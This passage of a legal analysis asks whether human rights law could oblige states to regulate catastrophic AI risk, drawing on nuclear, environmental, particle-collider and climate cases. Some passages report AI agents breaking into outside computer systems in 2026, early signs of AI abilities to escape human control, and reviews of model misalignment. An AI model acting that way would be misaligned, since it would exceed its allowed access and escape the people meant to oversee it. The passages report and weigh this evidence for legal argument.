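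The second danger was that the tests would crack the atolls and make "an accident of catastrophic proportions" more likely. The Committee called this claim "highly controversial even in concerned scientific circles" and said it could not determine whether the claim was correct. This is a discouraging precedent for a claim about loss of control over AI, on which experts disagree at least as much. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened cases for the European Court, had responded similarly to a nearly identical complaint. European Sources Online reports that the Commission considered "mere suspicion or conjecture" insufficient and declined to judge the scientific reports itself.

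A second Dutch case began when claimants asked the courts to declare that the Netherlands could not take part in any NATO use of nuclear weapons. The Dutch Supreme Court dismissed the case in 2001, relying on the International Court's refusal to call every use illegal and saying that defence policy was a matter for the government. More than 2,000 of the claimants then went to the UN Human Rights Committee. They argued that "imminent" must mean something different for nuclear weapons than for other dangers, presumably because a warning might come too late. In *Aalbersberg and 2,084 other Dutch citizens v. Netherlands* (2006), the Committee repeated the test from the cruise missile case without answering that argument, and found that the claimants were not victims.

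The only right-to-life claim among the eight to receive a full judgment on its merits came from the daughter of a British serviceman. Her father was on Christmas Island, in the Pacific, during nuclear tests in 1957 and 1958. She was born in 1966 and was diagnosed with leukaemia at about four. She argued that Britain should have warned her parents and monitored her health. The Court could not consider the tests themselves because Britain had accepted individual complaints only from January 1966.

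In *L.C.B. v. The United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights said for the first time that a state must take "appropriate steps to safeguard the lives of those within its jurisdiction". It repeated this in *Osman* four months later, and European case law on protecting life has built on it since. The general duty that supporters of AI regulation rely on therefore comes from a nuclear case, though the claimant lost. She had not proved that her father was exposed to radiation. Even if he had been, Britain would have had to act only if it had appeared likely in the late 1960s that his exposure put her at real risk. In 1993, an English judge who heard extensive expert evidence had found no causal link between a father's exposure and leukaemia in children he later had, so the Court concluded that Britain could not have been expected to act on the link decades earlier.

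In *Brincat*, the Maltese asbestos case, research had already shown that asbestos killed people, and Malta had ignored it. In *L.C.B.*, by contrast, research had not established the link even by the time of the judgment. AI risk falls between the two, because researchers have published many warnings but cannot point to victims.

Two points limit how far *L.C.B.* favours governments. Pekkanen (1998), dissenting in the related *Case of McGinley and Egan v. The United Kingdom*, notes that the Court thought there might have been a duty to tell L.C.B.'s parents if there had been reason to believe she was in danger. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2026), a partisan source, the law firm McCue Jury & Partners also says that a newly found government paper contradicts decades of official denials of fallout from the Pacific tests. Proof of fallout would undermine the finding on her father's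 exposure, but it would not by itself connect his exposure to her illness.

On the same day, the European Court of Human Rights held in *McGinley and Egan v United Kingdom* (1998) that it had no power to consider a right-to-life complaint by two veterans of the Christmas Island tests. The complaint was about events in 1958, before Britain accepted individual complaints, and the veterans had not raised it with the Commission first.

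### Waste and power stations

Between 1945 and 1952 a Canadian state company dumped nuclear waste around Port Hope, a town of 10,000 people in Ontario. Residents unknowingly used some of it to build their houses. Officials dug up contaminated material at about 400 places, but around 200,000 tons remained in the town in "temporary" dumps, one of them roughly 100 yards from the public swimming pool. In 1980 the chair of a local environmental group complained to the Committee on behalf of herself, 129 named residents and future generations. She said radiation in the town exceeded the regulator's limits.

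In *E.H.P. v. Canada* (1982), reprinted in Robb's *International Environmental Law Reports*, the UN Human Rights Committee said that a complaint about radioactive waste dumps raised "serious issues" about the duty to protect life. It rejected the complaint because the complainant had not first sued in Canada, where she could have sought court orders against the owners of the dumps and the regulator. She had argued that a lawsuit would be futile because radiation injuries take so long to appear that nobody could prove them. The Committee did not decide whether anyone can complain on behalf of future generations.

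The two Swiss power station cases were not strictly right-to-life claims. People living near the Mühleberg plant objected when its operator applied to extend its licence and increase its output. The Swiss government rejected their objections, and no court could review its decision on safety. In *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), they complained to the European Court that the lack of court review denied them a fair hearing. To have a right to a hearing, they had to show that the decision directly affected their right under Swiss law to protection of their life, health and property.

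The Court rejected the complaint by twelve votes to eight. It said the residents had not shown that the plant put them in serious and specific personal danger or, "above all", that the danger was imminent. The dissenters objected that, on this reasoning, people would have to be irradiated before they could go to court.

In *Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000), neighbours of the Beznau plant relied on a technical report on its defects. The Grand Chamber still ruled against them, by twelve votes to five. It saw their case as an attack on the use of nuclear energy in general, and said that each state should decide how to regulate nuclear power through its own democratic process. That statement is probably the most useful one in the nuclear cases for a government defending its AI policy. In the 1970s, German constitutional judges had been more willing to review nuclear licensing against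 the right to life.

### Why the claims failed

Five of the eight claims (the two Dutch cases, the Tahiti case and the two Swiss cases) failed mainly because the claimants could not show that they faced a sufficiently close danger. This supports the usual summary that human rights bodies condemn nuclear weapons in general texts but reject claims from people who rely on those texts. In the Tahiti case, the Committee did both in one document, ruling that the residents were not victims and then repeating its 1984 statement about the greatest threats to life.

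The other three claims failed for reasons other than remoteness. The Port Hope complaint failed only because the claimant had not gone to court in Canada. Nobody had yet proved an injury, but the complaint stood out because the hazard already existed near people's homes, at levels the regulator could measure. *McGinley and Egan* failed on timing and procedure. In *L.C.B.*, the harm had already happened, and the difficulty was what the government could have known.

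Most of these decisions are also old, and the Tahiti residents might get further today. In the Torres Strait case the Committee agreed to examine a complaint about a danger that was partly in the future, and in the pesticide case it relaxed the burden of proof where the state held the evidence. The European Court has since adopted a precautionary approach to pollution. But in each of those cases people were already living with the hazard, unlike the Dutch claimants or someone who complains today about a future AI disaster.

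Campaigners have had slightly more success with the Committee's reviews of states' regular reports. In 2015 the Committee criticised France for rejecting 98.3 percent of claims for damage from its Pacific tests, and it later cited that criticism in paragraph 66 as the basis for the duty to compensate victims. In 2021 civil society groups used the same procedure to challenge the nuclear policies of Canada and France, according to Salisbury CND's *The nuclear weapons policies of Canada and France have recently been challenged* (2021). People can send the Committee information about a state's record without being victims themselves, but the Committee responds only with recommendations, which governments can and do ignore.

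### How AI differs

In the nuclear cases, governments owned the missiles and set off the bombs, so claimants could invoke both the stricter duty not to endanger life and the duty to protect it. A claimant in an AI case could normally invoke only the duty to protect, because private companies build the models. If claims based on the stricter duty failed, claims based only on the duty to protect will not be easy to win.

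The comparison with power stations is better for the claimant. Companies ran the Swiss plants, but only after the government had examined their safety, granted a limited licence and attached conditions. The neighbours wanted a court to repeat that examination. In a country that licenses no AI developers, a claimant could say that no public authority had made such an examination. *Athanassoglou* would also be less persuasive there, because the Court was deferring to a decision that Switzerland had made. A government could answer that leaving an industry unlicensed is also a democratic decision, which would be more convincing if its parliament had debated it.

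The lack of a treaty is a greater obstacle. The Committee based the duties in paragraph 66 on existing treaties, including those on non-proliferation, nuclear testing, and biological and chemical weapons. Iwasawa argued in 2016 that broad ratification allowed the Committee to be firm. No treaty limits who may develop advanced AI or how powerful it may become. If the Committee wrote a similar paragraph about AI now, it would have to rely mainly on the Covenant itself, and states would say, as the United States did in 2017, that it was inventing obligations. On the other hand, Salvioli's stated reason for not condemning nuclear possession outright was that a treaty permits a few states to keep nuclear weapons, and no AI treaty gives a similar permission.

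AI models also differ from the weapons in paragraph 66, which kill indiscriminately by their nature, because most people use AI models for ordinary work. Civil nuclear power is the closer match in this respect, and the Committee does not condemn it. The Committee mentions radioactive accidents only among the disasters for which states should prepare.

### Could paragraph 66 cover AI that helps make biological weapons?

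The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) bans biological agents that people hold without a peaceful justification, and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. A general-purpose AI model is neither, so the ban on developing biological weapons would not apply to a company whose model explains how to grow and spread a deadly virus.

But paragraph 66 also requires states to stop weapons of mass destruction from spreading, "including measures to prevent their acquisition by non-state actors". A terrorist group could acquire a biological weapon by stealing, buying or learning to make one. If an AI model teaches the group to make one, restricting that help is, on an ordinary reading, a measure to prevent acquisition. Biological weapons are clearly included, since the Human Rights Committee cites the 1972 treaty in its list of states' obligations. Some Committee members had warned during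 the drafting against concentrating on nuclear weapons alone.

The phrase that troubled Clark, "in accordance with their international obligations", does little to weaken this argument. The main states that host frontier developers have all joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which requires them to prevent anyone on their territory from developing such weapons. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) requires every state to prohibit non-state actors from acquiring them and to control related materials, a term that includes some technology. Neither text mentions AI, and governments could dispute whether a chatbot's answers count as "technology" under the resolution.

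The harder question is what counts as "necessary". Blocking a model that only repeats textbook material would do little to stop proliferation. If careful tests showed that people without training could complete dangerous steps only with a model's help, a state would struggle to justify doing nothing. The necessary measures would then probably be the usual safeguards against misuse, such as filters, which leave the rest of the model usable. Publishing such a model for anyone to download would be the most difficult case, because users can remove the filters and the company cannot take the model back.

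Paragraph 66 might also apply to AI in nuclear command systems. It tells states to protect against accidental use, and the 1984 comment had already listed mechanical failure as a cause. A government that let an AI system advise on launching missiles would need to show that it had guarded against the system's errors.

None of this would have helped the Dutch claimants. They quoted General comment 14 at length, and the Committee still asked how the danger affected each of them. Someone who feared an AI-assisted epidemic would face the same question, and could answer it only by pointing to something like a known plot or a first outbreak. The reporting procedure doesn't require anyone to show that they are personally affected, and it applies to the United States. If the Committee applies paragraph 66 to an American developer, it will most likely do so by asking the United States about AI and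 biological weapons at its next review.

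## How do courts find a risk when experts disagree?

In the Tahiti case, the Human Rights Committee said it could not decide whether French nuclear tests might crack an atoll, because scientists disagreed. A government defending its AI policy would ask judges to say the same about AI risk. Some courts have gone further, by invoking the precautionary principle or by spelling out what a claimant must show before the state has to respond to an improbable disaster.

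### Precaution, weak and strong

Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay in preventing serious or irreversible harm. The principle entered European treaty law with the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. Lawyers disagree about whether it is also customary law, which can bind states that have not accepted it in a treaty. When the European Communities defended their ban on hormone-treated beef in the 1990s, they argued that it was. The United States replied that precaution was only an "approach", and the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to settle the point in 1998. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law. Druzin and colleagues argue that the principle now covers any existential risk to humanity, though they acknowledge that its exact legal scope is still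 debated.

On a weak reading, precaution permits a government to regulate before anyone has proved the danger. In 1996 the European Commission banned exports of British beef because of mad cow disease. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the ban two years later, reasoning that the institutions need not wait until the reality and seriousness of a health risk are fully clear. This reasoning would help a government defend AI regulation against a developer's legal challenge, but it would not help a citizen who complains that the government has not regulated.

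On a strong reading, the precautionary principle requires the government to act. Under EU nature law, for example, authorities may allow a project that could affect a protected site only if no reasonable scientific doubt remains that it will leave the site unharmed. The Court of Justice applied this rule to cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea in 2004. But the rule comes from a particular directive, and no comparable text protects people from AI.

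*The Limits of Climate Change Litigation*, an article on the European Court of Human Rights, identifies three demands in strong versions of the precautionary principle. Whoever creates a risk must prove that it is acceptable, a claimant needs only weak evidence that the risk exists, and the state must take specific and far-reaching measures. The article finds none of these in the Court's environmental case law. Druzin and colleagues' general argument requires the Court to treat precaution as a source of duties, but not to reverse the burden of proof.

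### A gold plant in Romania

Vasile Tătar and his son Paul lived about 100 metres from a plant in Baia Mare that used sodium cyanide to extract gold from old mining waste. The technology was new to Romania, and the state owned part of the company. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Tătar c. Roumanie* (2009), a 1993 study had found that a dam failure could contaminate the water with cyanide. In January 2000 the dam failed and about 100,000 cubic metres of polluted water escaped. It travelled 800 kilometres in two weeks, through Hungary and Serbia, and Hungary lost more than 1,200 tonnes of fish. According to the Council of Europe's *Tătar v. Romania*, the government then issued new permits that let the company keep storing chemicals behind the same dam.

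Paul had asthma, and his father believed that the cyanide had made it worse. The judges said they could reason from probabilities where the science was uncertain, but only with sufficient and convincing statistics. One hospital document showing a rise in respiratory disease was not enough to prove the link. The family still won because the plant posed a serious and substantial risk to their health and well-being, and Romania had not met the duties that this risk created. It had to assess the dangers before licensing the plant and take reasonable precautions, but the Court found no sign that officials had ever discussed the risks listed in the 1993 study.

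Supporters of a duty to regulate AI often cite this case, but the precautionary principle had little effect on its outcome. The judges mentioned the principle in a single sentence, saying that it "recommends" that states not delay. The 1993 study had made the danger foreseeable, and the accident had confirmed it. Although the family had invoked the right to life, the Court decided the case under the right to private and family life. The Court has since taken a precautionary approach under the right to life in *Cannavacciuolo*, but nobody in that case doubted that the waste was toxic.

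The more useful part of *Tătar* for a claim about AI is that the Court treated uncertainty about harm separately from uncertainty about danger. The family could not show that the cyanide had harmed Paul, but they could show that the plant was dangerous. A claimant worried about AI has no injury to prove and would have to establish only the danger. The Court was more lenient about proof of danger, but it could rely on official studies and a past accident.

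A claimant might also have less to prove if only the state can see the evidence. According to *The Limits of Climate Change Litigation*, the European Court has never shifted the burden of proof to a government in an environmental case, but it does so in other fields, such as when someone dies in custody and the authorities hold the records. Climate claimants cannot use that exception because they can read the same science as their governments. Someone suing over AI could argue that the best evidence is confidential tests on unreleased models. The Court would still expect some initial evidence of danger before asking the government to explain itself.

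### Kalkar and residual risk

German judges have come closest to a general rule for improbable technological disasters. In December 1972 the authorities issued the first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. This type of reactor produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. A regional court thought plutonium so dangerous that parliament should have written more specific rules for such reactors, and the question went to the Constitutional Court.

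In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld a law that allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution that current science and technology made necessary. The court inferred from the law's protective purpose that the probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and that the worse the consequences would be, the lower it must be. The law could accept the "residual risk" left after these precautions, because nobody can exclude every accident with absolute certainty.

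The judges would not say whether breeder reactors were a good idea. They wrote that "only the future will show" that, and that courts had no legal criteria for second-guessing parliament and the government in the meantime. But they held that where reasonable doubt exists about a danger, every organ of the state must make every effort to recognise it in time, and that parliament must act again if the danger later becomes somewhat probable.

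In practice, politicians reassessed the risk. The Kalkar reactor never went into operation. According to Kersten's *A Farewell to Residual Risk?* (2012), a German ethics commission concluded after the 2011 Fukushima accident that the risks of nuclear power had not changed, but that people now saw them as real and not just hypothetical, because such an accident had happened in a country as technologically advanced as Japan. Parliament then set a closing date for every German reactor. An AI accident abroad could have a similar effect.

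Kalkar's sliding scale appeals to people who fear a very large but not very likely AI disaster. In 1978, however, the judges were interpreting a licensing law that parliament had already passed, so they did not decide whether the same scale could oblige a state to pass such a law.

### Black holes at CERN

The Large Hadron Collider is a particle accelerator run by CERN, the European nuclear research organisation, in a 27-kilometre ring under the Swiss-French border. Before it started up in 2008, some people feared that it would create tiny black holes that could grow and swallow the Earth. Most physicists thought that any such black hole would evaporate at once. Their second argument did not depend on evaporation. Cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without harm, and certain very dense stars could not exist if tiny black holes could destroy them.

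A German woman living in Zurich asked the German courts to make the government press CERN to limit the collider's energy. She thought the planet might have less than five years left. The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) rejected her claim but stated a standard that sounds very favourable to claimants. The greater the potential harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act, and science must be able to exclude an apocalyptic outcome for all practical purposes. If experts seriously discuss a comprehensible route to catastrophe, or cannot fully exclude one, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state itself takes part in the dangerous activity, it must stop.

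She lost because she did not first show that there was a danger. The judges wanted a coherent account that dealt with the opposing arguments at a proper technical level. Hers relied on ideas such as an "atto-quasar" that, as she said herself, nobody had published or worked out even in outline. The judges also rejected chains of events that no one could check independently, because accepting them would let anyone block any experiment by inventing a warning to fit it. She had to meet these requirements however great the harm she feared.

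The judges held that a government must consider every defensible scientific view but need not follow each one. The dissenting scientists in this dispute claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, whereas most scientists held that the models' premises were impossible. The judges said that a court cannot resolve a scientific controversy, so it should check whether the government weighed the competing views responsibly. They distinguished Kalkar because nobody there had disputed that plutonium was deadly.

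This decision is the best precedent on the standard of risk for a claimant in an AI case, but three judges made it when refusing to hear a case. No German government has yet had to do anything because of it.

American courts dismissed a lawsuit over the Large Hadron Collider without deciding whether its experiments were dangerous. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued several federal agencies and CERN in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, arguing that the government should have prepared an environmental impact statement. The judge dismissed the case because the United States had paid only $531 million of the collider's cost of more than $5 billion, according to Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* (2009). On appeal, the Ninth Circuit held in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) that Wagner had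 no right to sue without a "credible threat of harm", because he had alleged, at most, that the experiments might have adverse consequences.

A group of physicists, two of them Nobel laureates, intervened in the appeal over the Large Hadron Collider partly because they thought the claimants had misread their earlier brief as support, according to their lawyers at the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009). The European Court of Human Rights also refused to stop the collider's launch but left a complaint about the right to life for later, Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported.

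Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, argued that judges could review a dispute between experts without mastering the physics, by asking how the experts had reached their conclusions and whether loyalty or self-interest might have affected them. This approach suits AI, where much of the evidence about safety comes from companies that profit from releasing the models.

AI claimants would have a much stronger scientific case than the collider's opponents. Their warnings come from leading researchers, and while CERN could cite cosmic rays as natural evidence that its collisions were safe, there is no similar evidence for AI because no one has ever observed a system more capable than humans. But the collider's opponents could identify the danger more specifically, by naming the machine, the energy level and the starting date.

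### Why climate claimants had it easier

Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, line by line, so a state that is later sued would find it hard to deny them. In the *Urgenda* case the Dutch government did not contest the basic science, and the European Court of Human Rights relied heavily on the IPCC in its 2024 climate judgment.

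As a result, climate claimants have not needed precaution to establish that the danger exists. They would need it to rely on the worst possibilities, such as runaway warming or the collapse of civilisation. The legal scholar Benoit Mayer, quoted in *The Limits of Climate Change Litigation*, notes that a precautionary approach would justify taking the small risk of such outcomes into account. Courts have so far ordered emission cuts on the basis of harms that scientists consider likely. Arguments about catastrophic AI risk mostly concern harms that many experts consider unlikely, and governments have not endorsed any shared account of them.

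### What an AI claimant could file in late 2026

The nearest equivalent to an IPCC report is the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. About thirty governments nominated experts to advise on it, but the authors had the final say over the text, so no government is committed to the findings. The first edition, in January 2025, recorded broad agreement that AI at the time could not escape human control. It also reported that experts disagreed about the following years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because of its severity. The second edition, in February 2026, found early signs of the abilities AI would need to escape control, but not at a level that would allow it to do so.

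The evidence on misuse is firmer. According to the second edition, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A court would find this easier to use than a forecast, because it describes tests of existing products and the companies evidently took the results seriously.

The UN General Assembly also created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, over American objections. The members serve in a personal capacity and are supposed to assess evidence without telling governments what to do. The panel could eventually give judges a neutral source, but governments can disown its findings more easily than IPCC summaries, which they approve line by line.

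In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction, or something similarly bad, at 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. Only about 15 percent of those invited took part, and a government would point out that the wording alone doubled the answer.

Claimants should also handle older surveys with care. Druzin and colleagues write that the researchers in the 2022 survey who considered a nuclear-scale catastrophe possible put the odds of extinction at 10 percent or more. That survey asked only whether such a catastrophe was plausible, and the odds come from a different survey cited in the same footnote.

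AI developers have themselves warned of the risk. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the one-sentence statement on extinction that Oliver Dowden later repeated at the UN. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. A judge might give these warnings some weight because companies rarely describe their own product as a possible threat to humanity. Critics reply that such warnings also advertise the product's power and may lead to rules that suit the largest firms.

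The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, would also go into the file, though nobody died in them.

The case for catastrophic AI risk would probably satisfy the German court's demand for a coherent account, because experts publish on these risks, argue about them and can test parts of the theory in experiments. The European Court has demanded more, including a danger close in time and place.

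### The sceptics' evidence

The most valuable recent document for a government may be a review by worried researchers at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The review, published in October 2026, covers the section on misalignment in Anthropic's risk report. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, and METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. A government could quote this conclusion accurately, and METR has no obvious interest in reassuring anyone.

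METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards or training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. The finding, though good evidence of the risk in July 2026, is therefore poor evidence of the risk in 2028. Under *Kalkar*, a government that relied on it would have to check again as the models improved.

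Good forecasters are also less worried than AI specialists. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting events, and paid them to debate for months. The median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 2 percent. For extinction the figures were 3 percent and about 0.4 percent. A judge might reasonably prefer the superforecasters' estimates, because they have a proven record and the AI experts may have chosen their work because they were worried.

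However, the superforecasters' record on AI is poor. In the same tournament, they gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The experts did little better, giving it an 8.6 percent chance.

Further debate does not seem to bring the two sides together. The same institute later asked 11 worried and 11 sceptical participants to spend eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. Neither group moved far. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. A few days of cross-examination seems unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

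The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to any numerical estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI. They argue that a probability needs either a record of similar events or a tested theory that predicts the event, and that such an extinction has neither. They consider these estimates personal opinions in numerical form and say governments should not base policy on them. This objection is persuasive against any single figure, but it applies equally to a government's claim that the risk is negligible. It also gives reason to treat the risk as uncertain, which is when precaution is meant to apply.

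### A worked example

Suppose a court accepted that there is a 1 percent chance over the next ten years of an AI disaster that kills 10 percent of people. Each person's chance of dying in it over the decade would be 1 percent of 10 percent, or 0.1 percent. That is 0.01 percent a year, or 1 in 10,000.

Safety regulators publish limits for risks of this size. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as normally intolerable for people living near a hazardous industry. The limit for workers is 1 in 1,000. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, operators must reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Dutch limit for homes near hazardous plants is 1 in a million.

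| Chance over ten years of a disaster killing 10% of people | Yearly risk to each person | Under the British limits for the public |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | Ten times the limit |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | At the limit |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | Tolerable only if further reduction would cost far too much |
| 0.01% | 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable |

The stipulated risk is about four times a person's yearly chance of dying on Britain's roads, which is roughly 1 in 40,000. It also exceeds a separate British limit for large accidents, under which the regulator considers a single accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its yearly chance is above 1 in 5,000. In the example, the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000 and about 800 million people would die.

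The superforecasters estimated a 2 percent chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. Spread evenly over the 78 years, that gives each person a yearly risk of roughly 1 in 39,000, about the same as the risk of dying on the roads. The AI experts' estimate of 12 percent gives a yearly risk of 1 in 6,500, which is above the British limit.

A court would still have good reasons to refuse the calculation. Engineers estimate a chemical plant's risk from records of how often valves, tanks and operators fail, and nobody has such records for AI catastrophes. The table also shows that the legal answer depends almost entirely on the starting figure. The same technology can be forbidden or acceptable depending on which published estimate is used, so a judge who picked a figure would be deciding the scientific dispute after all.

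An average yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 could describe either an industry that reliably kills 800,000 people worldwide every year or one that will most likely kill nobody. The European Court instead asks whether a danger is real and immediate for the claimant, and it has not adopted a numerical threshold.

Finally, the 1 percent risk covers AI developers everywhere, so France or Britain could reduce only part of it by regulating its own companies. The calculation also leaves out any lives that AI might save.

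A claimant could use the arithmetic more modestly, by asking for the government's risk analysis and comparing its figure with the limits that the state already applies to chemical plants. Ministers who call the danger acceptable must have some idea of how likely it is, and the German judges expect a government to exhaust the available sources of knowledge and carry out an expert risk analysis. If the government has no figure and no analysis, a court can judge that omission much more easily than the probability of a catastrophe.

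## How strictly would a court review a state's AI policy after KlimaSeniorinnen?

Switzerland lost the KlimaSeniorinnen climate case in 2024 partly because its government had never worked out how much greenhouse gas the country could still emit. The European Court of Human Rights doubted that a climate policy could be effective without that figure. Like catastrophic AI risk, climate change is a worldwide danger that grows with time and comes largely from private activity, so the judgment is the nearest European precedent for reviewing a whole policy on AI.

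### The case

KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz is an association of more than 2,000 women in Switzerland, with an average age of 73. According to the European Court of Human Rights' Grand Chamber judgment in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (9 April 2024), the association and several members wrote to the Swiss government in November 2016, saying that heatwaves endanger older women more than other people. They asked for emissions cuts of at least 25 percent by 2020 and 50 percent by 2030, compared with 1990. One of these members, born in 1931, had collapsed in her doctor's waiting room on a hot day in 2015. She died before the judgment.

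Officials refused the request, and two Swiss courts held that climate change did not affect the women enough for them to sue. The Federal Supreme Court also thought there was still some time to prevent dangerous warming, much as the Human Rights Committee did in the Torres Strait Islanders' case. When the case reached Strasbourg, eight other governments intervened, and most supported Switzerland's argument that judges should not use the Convention to enforce climate policy.

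The Grand Chamber found by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had breached Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private and family life and the home. The only dissenter, Judge Eicke, thought his colleagues had created a new right. The Court also held unanimously that the Swiss courts had denied the association a hearing, in part because they had not considered compelling scientific evidence. It let the association sue but rejected the complaints of the four individual women.

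### Private life instead of the right to life

The women had also relied on the right to life. The judges thought it "more questionable" whether Switzerland's failings had life-threatening consequences, and they unanimously declined to decide the point. Article 8 was easier to apply because it covers damage to health, well-being and quality of life. The Court said that its principles under the two articles are similar to a very large extent and that it would draw on both. The duties it then described would therefore probably carry over to a right-to-life case, but the claimant would first have to meet a threshold that the Court described without applying.

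The threshold in paragraph 513 of the judgment is a "real and imminent" risk to life. In a climate case, this may mean a "serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life" that is close to the claimant both materially and in time. The judges said that courts should interpret this in light of the grave risk that climate damage will be inevitable and irreversible, and that a serious risk of a significant fall in life expectancy should be enough for a person who meets the strict conditions for suing as an individual.

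A claimant in an AI case would quote the Court's language on irreversible harm, since few harms are as irreversible as extinction. It would be harder to show that the threat is "sufficiently ascertainable". In KlimaSeniorinnen, the Court had evidence that heatwaves had caused tens of thousands of premature deaths in Europe since 2000, and no government gave it a reason to doubt that evidence.

A rough calculation shows what the remark about life expectancy could mean for AI. If there is a 1 percent chance over ten years of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, as stipulated, someone with 40 years left to live has a 0.1 percent chance of losing most of them. That reduces their life expectancy by about two weeks. If the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade is 10 percent, the loss is nearly four years. A judge probably wouldn't call two weeks a significant decline, but four years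 surely is one, so the answer again depends on whose estimate the judge accepts.

Another passage weakens a likely government defence of AI, that people mostly use it for emails and code. The Court said that complaints about climate inaction fit best among its cases on activities that can, by their nature, put life at risk, even though it had observed that emissions come from basic activities such as farming, transport and housing as well as from obviously dangerous ones. A government using this defence would have to explain why harmless everyday use should count for more with AI than with cars.

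### Causation and the small emitter

According to the Court, claimants in climate cases have to show four links: between emissions and climate change, between climate change and people's rights, between a state's conduct and the risk to particular people, and between the worldwide harm and that state's share of it. The first link is a matter of science, and none of the governments disputed it.

For the third, the Court did not require proof that the harm would have been avoided if the state had met its duty. It is enough that reasonable measures "could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm". This test predates the Court's climate case law, and the Court cited *O'Keeffe v. Ireland* (2014), about the sexual abuse of a pupil at an Irish school. An AI claimant could therefore rely on the test even if the rest of the climate reasoning did not apply.

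In KlimaSeniorinnen, Switzerland argued that its contribution was small, at about a thousandth of the world's emissions. The Court replied that each state has its own share of responsibility and cannot evade it by pointing to other states, whether or not they are parties to the Convention. On this view, France could not defend a lack of AI rules simply by saying that the leading companies are American and Chinese.

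But AI risk may not add up the way emissions do. Every tonne that Switzerland avoids reduces warming a little, whatever China does. If the greatest danger comes from the world's most reckless developer, strict rules in France might hardly reduce it. A claimant would do better to argue from misuse, because a French model that taught people to spread a virus would be dangerous regardless of what other countries allowed. France also has influence as a market, since EU rules apply to American companies that offer their models in the EU.

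The Court based the idea of separate shares partly on the UN climate treaties, under which states accept different responsibilities according to their capabilities. There is no such treaty for AI. But the Court also relied on the general law of state responsibility, under which several states can each be responsible for their own part in the same harm.

### Narrow on aims, wide on means

In most environmental cases, the Court leaves governments a wide margin of appreciation. In KlimaSeniorinnen, it gave states little room to choose whether to combat climate change and what targets to set, but plenty of room to choose how to meet those targets. The judges narrowed the margin on the first two choices mainly because the threat is grave and because governments broadly agree on what is at stake and have already promised to reach carbon neutrality. They also mentioned the states' poor record over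 several decades and the risk that short-term interests would prevail over the needs of future generations.

The gravity of the threat is the easiest of these reasons to apply to AI. There is some agreement among governments, but less than on climate change. In November 2023, France and 27 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which says that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A state that signed it would struggle to persuade a court that it was free to do nothing. But the declaration sets no target, so a court that gave France little discretion over its aims would have nothing specific to hold it to.

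Even in climate cases, review can be lenient. In *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (2025), the Court found no breach although Norway had licensed oil exploration in the Barents Sea without first assessing the emissions from burning the oil. The Court accepted that it was enough for Norway to make that assessment before approving extraction.

### What the Court checks, and where Switzerland failed

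Paragraph 550 of the judgment lists what the Court will look for. It asks whether the national authorities have had due regard to the need to:

1. set a date for carbon neutrality and quantify the emissions that remain until then, through a carbon budget or an equivalent method;
2. set intermediate targets that could, in principle, achieve the overall goal;
3. provide evidence that they are meeting the targets;
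4. keep the targets up to date, using the best available evidence;
5. act in good time, and in an appropriate and consistent manner, when they make and carry out the rules.

The Court assesses these together, so a failure on one of them does not necessarily put a state in breach.

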